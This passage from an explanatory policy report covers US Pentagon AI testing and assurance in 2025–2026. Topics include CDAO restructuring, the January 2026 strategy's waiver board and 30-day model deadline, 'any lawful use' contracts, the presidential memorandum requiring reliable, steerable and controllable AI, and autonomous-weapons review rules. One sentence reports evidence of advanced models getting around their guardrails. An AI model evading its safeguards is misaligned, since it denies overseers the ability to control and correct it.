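The article reported that the new cell also took in "maturing" AI assurance and testing work. The February chart still shows a separate assurance unit, so the cell may have taken only part of that work. Plumb's plan brought some testing closer to the teams trying out new products, months before the Trump administration's larger changes.

### The departures of spring 2025

Plumb had said that the career and technical staff would stay and that the office was almost fully staffed after a hiring push. A few months later, current and former officials described an exodus. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* named several senior people who had left, including Bonnie Evangelista, the acting deputy for acquisition and assurance. The head and team of the Defense Digital Service, a group of technologists within the CDAO, had also left.

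Some staff left through the administration's programmes to shrink the federal workforce, and others chose to go. There was also talk of merging the office with other parts of the department. One unnamed official called the CDAO "clearly in crisis". Another official, speaking for the department, said many of the changes were meant to match staff to the office's functions and that the office was still carrying out its mission.

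The list of departures is evidence that the loss was real, even if the unnamed official had a grievance. The office would not say how many people had taken resignation offers, and no public breakdown shows how many came from assurance. It had also not publicly named a successor to Evangelista by the time of the report. The assurance unit had therefore lost the senior official directly above it, whether or not any of its own staff had left.

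### The end of the technology directorate

In July 2025, budget documents showed that the CDAO had abolished the post of chief technology officer and the directorate under it, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official attributed the decision to efficiency and told DefenseScoop that it had "minimal mission impact" because each of the other directorates had its own technical staff (*Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*).

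That may be true, but the official would not say where the directorate's people, duties and money had gone, so nobody outside the department can tell whether the change affected AI testing. MeriTalk found that the directorate had already disappeared from the office's website.

The same budget requested nothing for a smaller account that had paid for Responsible AI and assurance work. According to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a commercial summary of the budget documents, the account received about $13 million in fiscal 2024 and $9.3 million in 2025. It funded an online assurance portal, a programme for red-teaming advanced AI, and the Responsible AI Toolkit.

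The work may have continued despite the zero, because the summary describes the activities as being consolidated and realigned. The 2026 request for a much larger account, Alpha-1, rose from $53 million to $583 million, and HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* lists test tools and Responsible AI among the account's purposes. But Alpha-1 also covers data labelling, commercial AI models and cloud computing for allied forces. The summary gives no separate figure for testing, so its funding could have risen or fallen.

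### The move of August 14

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary of Defense Stephen Feinberg placed the CDAO under the "authority, direction, and control" of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. Feinberg's memo, described in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*, gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy and required him to recommend changes to the CDAO's charter, the directive that sets out its powers. In it, Feinberg also promised to preserve the duties that the law gives the office.

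The CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, began in 2018 under the department's chief information officer. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO and had it report directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the August 2025 move "an effective demotion".

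The CDAO's loss of rank matters most when it disagrees with the research and engineering office. The department had set up the two offices as equals. The CDAO's chief reported directly to the deputy secretary and could take a dispute there. The chief now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can settle the dispute. Concerns from the assurance staff must pass through one more level to reach the deputy secretary.

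Supporters argued that the move would bring research, development and use of AI together. In its announcement, the CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the department's adoption of AI. A defense official promised that it would not add layers of review. One former official saw a possible advantage if the move meant AI was becoming a normal part of the department's work, but doubted that a research office was the right place for rapid deployment.

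Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was more critical. He argued in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025) that the military would see taking the office away from the deputy secretary as a sign that AI was not a priority. Plumb and Michael Horowitz, another former Pentagon official, expected new bureaucratic barriers. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), they also worried that the department would treat working tools as research projects. Plumb had run the arrangement she was defending, so she knew how it worked but may have been biased toward it.

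Their concern had a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly felt that this reduced the unit's influence, and Congress later required its director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could consider the same arrangement for the CDAO, or ask GAO to study how different reporting lines affect the safe and rapid fielding of AI.

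In May 2026, Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting deputy head, gave the department's answer in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the move had made AI more prominent and freed the CDAO from running its own business office, letting it concentrate on delivery. In December 2025, four months after the move, the office had launched GenAI.mil, which gives the department's staff access to generative AI. CDAO's *Organization* later reported a million users. This is at least some evidence against the prediction that the demotion would slow AI down, though the site's success may owe more to the quality of its commercial models.

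Nearly all of this argument was about how fast the department would adopt AI, and much less of it was about whether anyone would test the AI properly. The move had a possible benefit for testers because Michael also oversaw the developmental testing office. The two groups could now share tools and staff without negotiating across separate parts of the Pentagon.

But Michael also had to deliver AI quickly and report progress to Feinberg every month. The memo ordered that "All actions must accelerate, not impede, our ability to field AI capabilities." It made no exception for serious faults found late in testing. Although testers can save a programme time by finding a serious fault early, finding one a week before launch will almost certainly impede fielding.

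### What remains of the testing work

The office's leadership changed shape over the following year. The table compares the February 2025 chart with CDAO's *Leadership* in September 2026:

| | February 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief reports to | Deputy Secretary | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Assurance | Unit under the deputy for acquisition and assurance | No listed leader has assurance in their title |
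| Responsible AI | Unit under the deputy for policy | Deputy for policy listed, but not the units below |
| Chief technology officer | On the chart | Post abolished in 2025 |
| Deputies for delivering AI | One, for scaled capabilities | Three, for warfighting, intelligence and enterprise uses |

Two former heads of assurance had moved into delivering AI tools. Jonathan Elliott, who had been director of assurance and then the first head of the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, was the deputy for enterprise uses in April 2026, according to CDAO's *Jonathan Elliott*. He had launched GenAI.mil. By September, David Jin was the acting deputy. Jin had led the AI Assessment and Assurance division, where he developed the department's approach to evaluating large language models, and then led the rollout of GenAI.mil.

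GenAI.mil has probably benefited from being run by people who understand testing, because they are more likely to ask for evidence before adding a model. But they were also responsible for getting the product to users, so they could not replace an independent reviewer. The office describes the tools on the site as certified safe for a category of sensitive but unclassified information. That certification is about protecting data, not whether the tools' answers are correct.

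Some testing work continued into 2026. JATIC and the frameworks were still on the office's website in July, and the Responsible AI Division still existed, though Oliverio reported that it was short of staff. The office may also have kept an assurance division below the level shown on its leadership page. If so, public information does not identify its head, size or budget.

This became harder to find out in November 2026, when the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its leaders from its website. The announcement of the new name, as Newsroom America relayed it, did not mention testing or assurance. Vincent reported that the Pentagon would not confirm who was running Maven, and that an anonymous source said the director appointed that summer had already left the post.

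It is also unclear whether the office is hiring testers. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the Responsible AI vacancies during the restructuring, but did not say whether this applied to assurance staff. The CDAO's website had a careers link in September, but that does not show that any testing posts were open. The office has also taken on more work, including seven priority projects under the January 2026 AI strategy, so it may need more testers even if it has no plans to hire them.

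## The January 2026 AI strategy and the power to waive requirements

The CDAO's seven priority projects come from a six-page AI strategy that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026, and that the Department of War (2026) announced three days later. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells the department to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He makes no exception for uses where a mistake could kill someone. He also does not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

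### Testing on the list of blockers

Hegseth tells the department to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, security approvals, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification". It is unclear whether he means obstacles to testing, such as a long wait for a test range, or testing itself. The parallel with data sharing supports the first reading, which testers would welcome, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second.

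Critics have read it that way, and Hegseth's January 12 speech did little to reassure testers. He promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The strategy also changes what the CDAO measures. The office must track how fast the seven projects deploy AI, how much people use each system, and how much it helps the mission. Usage and mission impact will then be the main basis for deciding which systems get funded. The strategy does not require the office to track error rates or test coverage. The CDAO could count them as part of "mission impact", and its testers have good reason to argue for that, because people will use a convenient tool even if it is often wrong.

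Hegseth does want one kind of testing, which he calls "continuous field experimentation". Units get AI early, and developers collect their feedback "within days not years". Like operational testing, this involves real users, but there may be no one counting the software's errors. An analyst who sees the software mark a farm truck as a rocket launcher can report it. If the software fails to mark a real launcher, the analyst may never know it was there, so user feedback will tend to reveal false alarms but not misses.

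### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth put Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, in charge of removing obstacles. Michael was to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules not set by an act of Congress, and to refer other problems to higher officials for quick decisions. The department's AI testing manual is non-statutory, so the Board could in principle waive parts of it.

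The strategy has only one sentence about the Board. It doesn't say who the members are, whether testers get a hearing, what would justify a waiver or how long a waiver lasts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, pointed out to WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy also doesn't mention compensating controls, which are protections that replace a waived rule.

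Suppose the Army's vehicle-marking software is nearly ready, but the testers need four more months to film an independent set of images. The Board could waive the requirement on condition that the unit uses the software only in daylight, an analyst checks every mark, and the testers film the missing images during the first months of service. These conditions would keep most of the protection. But the Board could also waive the requirement without conditions, and nothing in the strategy favours imposing them.

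Michael's other duties make this a bigger problem. Hegseth also named him the department's single chief technology officer, with authority to make decisions and responsibility for the results, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The CDAO and the developmental testing office were already under him. So the official responsible for getting AI into use quickly also controls the board that can waive the rules for testing it. The operational test office is outside his control, but it had far fewer staff by then.

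The department does not appear to have published any of the Board's waivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Board has waived any testing requirements. It may have used the power rarely, or it may keep its decisions internal. The Board could also affect testing without granting any waivers. A programme manager who expects to get a waiver has less reason to agree to a tester's request for more time, and testers may not make such requests if they expect to be overruled.

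### New models within 30 days

Hegseth does not want the department working with models that are "months or years old". He ordered the CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models in future. The order does not require anyone to accept a model that fails its tests, but it limits the time for testing, because the 30 days start when the company releases the model, whether or not testers have access to it yet.

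Tillipman called this "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building ways to test AI throughout its life cycle. Some tests can be done within a month. A team can put thousands of stored questions to a new chatbot overnight and compare its answers with the old version's, and specialists can spend a week or two trying to make it fail. Recruiting ordinary users and running a realistic exercise will usually take more than a month.

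Testing work can also pile up. If three companies each release a new model every two months, the department receives 18 a year, or one about every 20 days. A team that takes the full 30 days to test each model will still be testing one when the next arrives, and it must repeat at least part of the work for each new version.

In March 2026, the department began looking for a way to automate as much of this testing as possible. The Defense Innovation Unit, working with the intelligence agencies, asked companies for a system that could assess new models "against mission-specific benchmarks as they are released", according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). The project is called MYSTIC DEPOT (DefenseScoop, 2026). Automation is a sensible approach, but the request came two months after the 30-day order, which suggests that the department set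 the deadline before it had the tools to test at that speed.

Practice has lagged behind the strategy. Hegseth announced on January 12 that Pentagon networks would offer Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI (Defense One, *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy*, 2026). Grok and ChatGPT did not join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil until August 31, more than seven months later (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

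*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described "months of security testing" before the department added the OpenAI product. This is an imperfect test of the 30-day rule, because adding a new supplier takes more work than updating a model from an existing one. But it shows that security testing continued despite the push for speed, at least for unclassified work. There is less evidence about tests of answer quality.

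### A different meaning for Responsible AI

Under the 2022 Pathway, Responsible AI meant putting the five ethical principles into practice at every stage of a system's life. Hegseth's section on the subject, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", is about something else. He bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and he wants models without usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. Three orders follow from this:

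| Order | Responsible official | Deadline | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a main criterion for buying models | CDAO | April 9, 2026 | No published benchmarks found |
| Put standard "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | July 8, 2026 | Seven companies reportedly accepted such terms by May |
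| Bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy | CDAO | None | No published change to the 2020 principles found |

The section is clearly about chatbots, since it refers to "responses to user prompts". Software that marks vehicles in video doesn't respond to prompts or express political views, so almost nothing in this version of Responsible AI applies to most of the image-recognition systems that the department's testers know best.

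It is hard to apply even to chatbots. After a model's initial training, developers tune it by using examples and ratings to shape its answers. The same tuning makes the model follow instructions, admit uncertainty and refuse dangerous requests. A tester would have to separate "ideological" tuning from the rest, usually without knowing how the company tuned the model.

Part of an objectivity benchmark is fairly easy to build. For questions with known answers, such as the range of a missile, a tester can count the errors. To check for political slant, the tester can ask a question about a politician twice, changing only the politician's party, and compare the answers.

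Judgments are much harder to check. Mark Dalton, in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, asked what objectivity would mean for a model "assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". Testers can check forecasts against events. If a model gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen. But that check may take years, and there is no similar way to check which target should come first.

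*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a law article on the strategy, also objects that contracting officers have no method for deciding whether a model meets the standard. The CDAO may have given them a benchmark privately. If not, they have to guess whether a model meets a main purchasing criterion.

### Whether the 2020 principles still apply

The strategy does not rescind or amend the five AI ethical principles, and Hegseth never mentions them. Defense One noted that the strategy also left the department's policy on human control of weapons in place, but warned that commanders might interpret that policy differently or ignore it.

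Other official documents still relied on the principles. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires AI in such weapons to be consistent with both the principles and the Pathway, according to the Department of War's announcement of the directive. The Department of the Air Force still had the Pathway on its AI policy page in March 2026, and the website of the Department of War's chief information officer still linked to the announcement of the principles in June. These web pages are weak evidence because they may simply be out of date. The department's agreement in October to GAO's recommendations on the working council and the Division's staffing is better evidence, because it would have been unlikely to agree to either if it thought it had ended the programme.

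The principles therefore still appear to be in force, but without much support from senior leaders. The order to bring existing guidance into line has no deadline, and it gives the CDAO a way to rewrite or drop the principles later.

The equitable principle looks the most vulnerable. In his January speech, Hegseth said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", according to Techdatorom's *Hegseth Vows to Purge Woke Influences From Military AI Development* (2026). He linked the phrase to diversity programmes. But testers who apply the principle by comparing error rates across regions or vehicle types are measuring accuracy, so they could do the same work under the reliable principle and might be wise to label it that way.

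### "Any lawful use"

AI companies usually attach a usage policy to their models that lists what customers agree not to do. Under "any lawful use" terms, the department can use a model for anything the law allows, even if the company's usual policy forbids it. Claw Times, relaying a Guardian report, said that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had agreed to such terms for classified work by May 2026. Civilian agencies may adopt similar terms. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* describes a draft contract clause that would let the government use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose".

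There is a good democratic argument for these terms. Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the military may do, and a software company has no obvious right to add its own rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a practical argument that the military faces uncertainty in its operations if the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses.

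But a lawful use can still be a bad idea. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, but it sets no maximum error rate for the software that helps them. A company that knows its model makes too many mistakes for a task can prohibit that use in its usage policy. Without that limit, someone in the department has to find the weakness and decide whether to use the model for the task anyway. *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues more generally that the terms shift risk management from companies to the government while the government is losing procurement staff. The terms therefore make testers and reviewers more necessary, even if the rest of the strategy reduces their influence.

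In late 2025, the department asked Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to accept all lawful uses of the model. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, partly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for them. In February 2026, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On August 27, that court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though the department remained free to choose its AI vendors. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a designation under a different law, according to Huamani (2026),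 in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still undecided on November 20, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. The California court's account shows how weak a vendor's limits are. Anthropic's restrictions depended on the department's willingness to accept them, because they existed only in the contract and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude.

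### The argument for speed

The department's best argument is that waiting also does harm, because troops keep using the old system while testers examine the new one. Suppose analysts' current software misses 20% of vehicles and a new version misses 10%. If 1,000 vehicles pass the cameras each month, delaying the new version by six months means 600 more missed vehicles. Nobody will attribute those misses to the delay, so officials usually aren't blamed for delaying a good system, as they are for approving a faulty one. Hegseth's order to accept more risk could be a reasonable correction for this imbalance.

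The pace of AI development strengthens the argument. Hegseth wrote that the leading models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If so, a long review can leave people using a model that is less capable and less safe than its replacement. Early use also reveals problems that test planners missed, and an opponent who fields AI earlier will learn from such problems sooner.

Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Michael has argued the department has historically used too little AI. The department's staff seem to have wanted more, since GenAI.mil had over 800,000 users by January 9, about a month after its launch, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Some of those people would probably have used an unapproved tool if they had no approved one.

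Critics reply that the department does not have to choose between speed and oversight. *Governance as a "Blocker"* objects to treating the two as a "zero-sum tradeoff", and says that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". The vehicle example supports the critics on one point. Holding back the new version causes 600 missed vehicles only if that version really misses 10%, and the department needs a test to know that. If the new version misses 30% in bad weather, rushing it into service makes things worse.

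Hegseth wants to give three million people access to leading AI models, and an error in one of those models would reach all its users at once.

Both sides are right about some systems. For a chatbot that drafts emails, a month of automated tests followed by close monitoring is probably plenty, and a year-long review would be a waste. The argument for fast testing is much weaker for AI that helps choose targets, because a later patch can't undo a strike. The military already uses AI this way. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The January strategy's main fault is that it sets the same expectations for both kinds of system.

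### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

In early June, President Trump issued orders on AI for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) keeps much of the January approach. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and buy the newest models quickly, and no company may have the ability to switch off or secretly alter a system the military depends on.

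But the memorandum also requires "rigorous security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is designed to have four qualities:

- **Reliable:** it performs as required, without failure, in given conditions.
- **Robust:** it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones it was not meant for.
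- **Steerable:** people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllable:** people can monitor what it does and correct it.

Steerability is close to what many AI researchers mean by alignment, so the President was asking for more of the quality that Hegseth had been willing to compromise on five months earlier. Controllability resembles the governable principle of 2020, but the traceable principle has no equivalent among the four.

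The text gives testers a presidential order to cite, which lends them some support in disputes with programme managers. It does not specify how much testing is enough, who must do it or what happens when a system fails. The Barrier Removal Board probably could not waive the whole requirement, because Hegseth, who created the Board, answers to the President. But the requirement is so general that the Board could waive a particular test and the department could still claim to have complied.

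The instructions for carrying it out matter more. The Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods to the White House. Neither the CDAO nor the operational test office has a named role in this work. The methods may be classified, so the public may not be able to judge them. Trump also called for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

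The memorandum also replaced the 2024 national security memo, which required risk practices that could have applied to the medical chatbots in the CDAO's red-teaming pilot. A new governance policy was due within 90 days.

Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year with measures to reduce the risk. The head of the agency must report each exception to the White House in writing within 30 days. This is a more careful waiver than the Barrier Removal Board's, for which Hegseth's strategy set no such conditions. He could add them with a short memo.

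Outside readers disagreed about how much had changed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a turn towards caution, which he attributed partly to evidence of advanced models getting around their guardrails. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to rights and privacy. Klare's view is more convincing on testing, because the testing requirement is new in this administration's military AI policy, but EPIC was mostly concerned with civil liberties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* warned that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it", and urged Congress to put the main parts into law. The board could not then waive those parts, because it can waive only non-statutory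 rules.

Klare also describes a June 2 executive order that lets companies voluntarily give the government their most advanced models for review before public release, through a process that the NSA sets up. This could help testers more than the general requirement to test does. If the NSA gave military testers access to a model a month before its public release, they would have about 60 days to examine it and still meet Hegseth's deadline.

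## Two rules that require AI to be assessed

Two rules require officials to assess particular AI systems. Directive 3000.09, which President Trump told the Pentagon to update in June 2026, covers autonomy in weapons. Senior officials can waive it because it is department policy. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act covers widely used AI of every kind, from chatbots to targeting software. Congress included no waiver in that law, but the assessments aren't due until January 2028.

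### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once activated, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the targets.

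The directive bans neither kind. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard than many people assume. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research center CSIS, noted of the 2012 version that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a review of recent defense acts, cites a Congressional Research Service analyst's reading that a commander can meet the standard by studying an area and deciding to launch a weapon that then works by itself.

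Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is responsible for getting AI into use quickly, and he takes part in only the first decision.

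Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, also by firing only at equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming

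A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would normally fall in the second group. Exempt weapons still need testing and ordinary approval. The acquisition office must also ensure that department guidance requires programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. This means there is review work even on weapons that the three officials never consider.

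The directive doesn't apply at all to some systems, including cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. It wouldn't cover the Army's vehicle-finding software as long as an analyst checks the marks and passes them on, even though a wrong mark could lead to a strike. If the Army installed the same software on an armed drone that attacked what it found, the drone would need the full review.

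An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures become substantially different from what the officials approved. This rule is hard to apply to machine learning. Retraining a model on a few thousand extra images changes its algorithm in some sense, but it would be impractical for the Vice Chairman to approve every update. Someone has to judge when the updates together amount to a substantial change.

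### What the staff prepare

The two reviews cover similar subjects, but the first is mostly about designs and plans, and the second is about results. The table summarizes the main items in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023).

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it. | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow it too. |
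| Failures | The design keeps their likelihood and consequences low. | Safety and security protections are in place, and staff monitor changes in the weapon's data, use and surroundings. |
| Testing | The team has plans for realistic tests, including against an opponent. | The tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions. |
| Correcting faults | No separate item | The team has shown that it can reprogram the weapon quickly. |
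| AI ethical principles | The team has plans for following the principles and the Pathway. | Use of the AI will be consistent with both. |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review. | Lawyers have finished a full review. |

For example, a drone might patrol a ten-kilometre square for 30 minutes and attack any rocket launcher it finds. The programme staff would start with the directive's flow chart, a series of yes-or-no questions about the exemptions. No exemption applies, because the drone chooses its own targets, uses lethal force and isn't defending anything.

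If the answer were less obvious, the staff could ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which advises programmes on whether they need a review and what problems are likely to come up. The group also helps the senior officials with their reviews. Its members come from the three under secretaries' offices, the department's lawyers, the CDAO, the operational test office and four parts of the Joint Staff. They must be federal employees or active-duty military, so contractors can't join, though they can write much of the evidence.

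For the first review, engineers would have to explain what the drone does when it reaches the edge of its square or its 30 minutes run out. It must break off the attack or get new instructions from an operator. They would also have to show how the design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. Testers would write the test plan, lawyers would assess whether the drone could comply with the law of war, and a Responsible AI specialist might plan how to document the training data.

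The directive sets no pass mark for the tests, but the evidence has to be strong enough for "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", meaning an attack on the wrong target. Suppose the testers want 90% confidence that the drone will attack fewer than one in 1,000 of the civilian trucks it encounters. By the same formula as for the vehicle-finding software, they need 2,302 independent encounters without an attack. The Army could not afford to fly them all, so the testers would have to simulate most of them and persuade the reviewers that the simulation was realistic.

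Even when a test result is good, officials must still decide whether the risk that testers measured is acceptable. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly not as achieving the lowest possible risk. That is sensible, because a weapon could achieve the lowest possible risk by never firing.

The requirement to reprogram the weapon quickly is easier to test. A team could pick a known fault, such as mistaking a crane for a launcher, and time how long it takes to correct the model, retest it and load it onto the drones. If that takes three months, a unit that finds a fault in combat will have to either use faulty drones for three months or stop using them until they are fixed.

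The directive requires more testing when the software changes after the first operational test. The operational test office can order tests of each new "operating state", such as searching, tracking or attacking. It can also order a new test of the whole weapon if developers change the rules for moving between states. For example, an update might let the drone go from tracking to attacking after two seconds instead of ten, giving an operator much less time to step in even though the image recognition hasn't changed.

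These testing rules apply whichever purchasing route a programme takes and whether or not it is on the operational test office's oversight list. They formally cover middle-tier programmes, which the office mostly doesn't oversee. But the office approves test plans only for major programmes and those on its list. For other programmes, the service that wants the weapon has more say over whether the testing was rigorous enough.

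The definition of fielding also leaves some room for argument. It includes prototypes in operational use, but not "testing, exercises, or experiments". A unit could therefore use the drone without the second review in one of the field experiments that the January 2026 strategy encourages, and officials would have to notice if the experiment gradually became ordinary use.

### Waivers, and how often reviews happen

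The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" at the request of the Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries. Soon after the directive's release, Human Rights Watch (2023) called this one of several significant loopholes. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the weapon would still have to meet the directive's other testing requirements. But those requirements are also non-statutory, so the Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive them separately.

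Congress has never written the directive into law, but it has gradually required the department to report more about it. Basumallik and colleagues list three steps:

- The fiscal 2024 defense act requires a briefing to the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys, including any that received waivers.
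- Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice to the committees within 30 days of each waiver.

The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It has to be unclassified, although the department can add a classified annex. The 30-day limit lets legislators ask questions while the waiver is still in effect, but they can't block it. Basumallik and colleagues also found that Section 1061 doesn't require another notice if a waiver runs past its estimated end, so an "urgent" exception could last for years. They suggest that Congress require updates.

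The public knows very little about how often the department applies these rules. In 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, according to Human Rights Watch. The services may have been buying only exempt weapons or avoiding designs that would need a review, or programmes may have been interpreting the exemptions generously. The public record doesn't show which.

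The 2023 version was supposed to make the process clearer. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added the flow chart, and that experts saw the new text as encouragement to build such weapons. Later that year, the Pentagon declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023)). The annual reports to Congress should now contain better information, but this provision, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it, doesn't require the department to publish them.

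### The update due in September 2026

Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the department had issued the update by early December. The January 2023 text applies until the department issues the update.

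A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department would do to limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The new version didn't exist yet, so his letter is evidence of concern in Congress, not of the Pentagon's plans.

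There are good reasons to update the directive anyway. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. CSIS proposes treating the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would be a large change for testers because the vehicle-finding software performs one of those steps, so it could come under the directive even with an analyst checking its marks.

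A wider definition would also give the reviewers much more work. If three of the department's most senior officials had to approve every program that helps to choose a target, they would either delay useful software or approve it without reading much of the evidence. A revision that covered targeting software would probably need a lighter review for most of that software.

### The common framework for AI models

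Section 1533 already covers some of the AI that the directive leaves out. It requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a cross-functional team, a group of people from different offices, to write one assessment framework for the AI models the department uses. According to the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the framework must include:

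- standards for how well models perform
- requirements for documenting how developers built them
- procedures for testing them
- compliance with ethical principles on the use of AI
- methods for assessing models, and time periods for validating them
- security requirements, including those of the federal programme that authorizes cloud services
- procedures for using assessments that other federal agencies have already done

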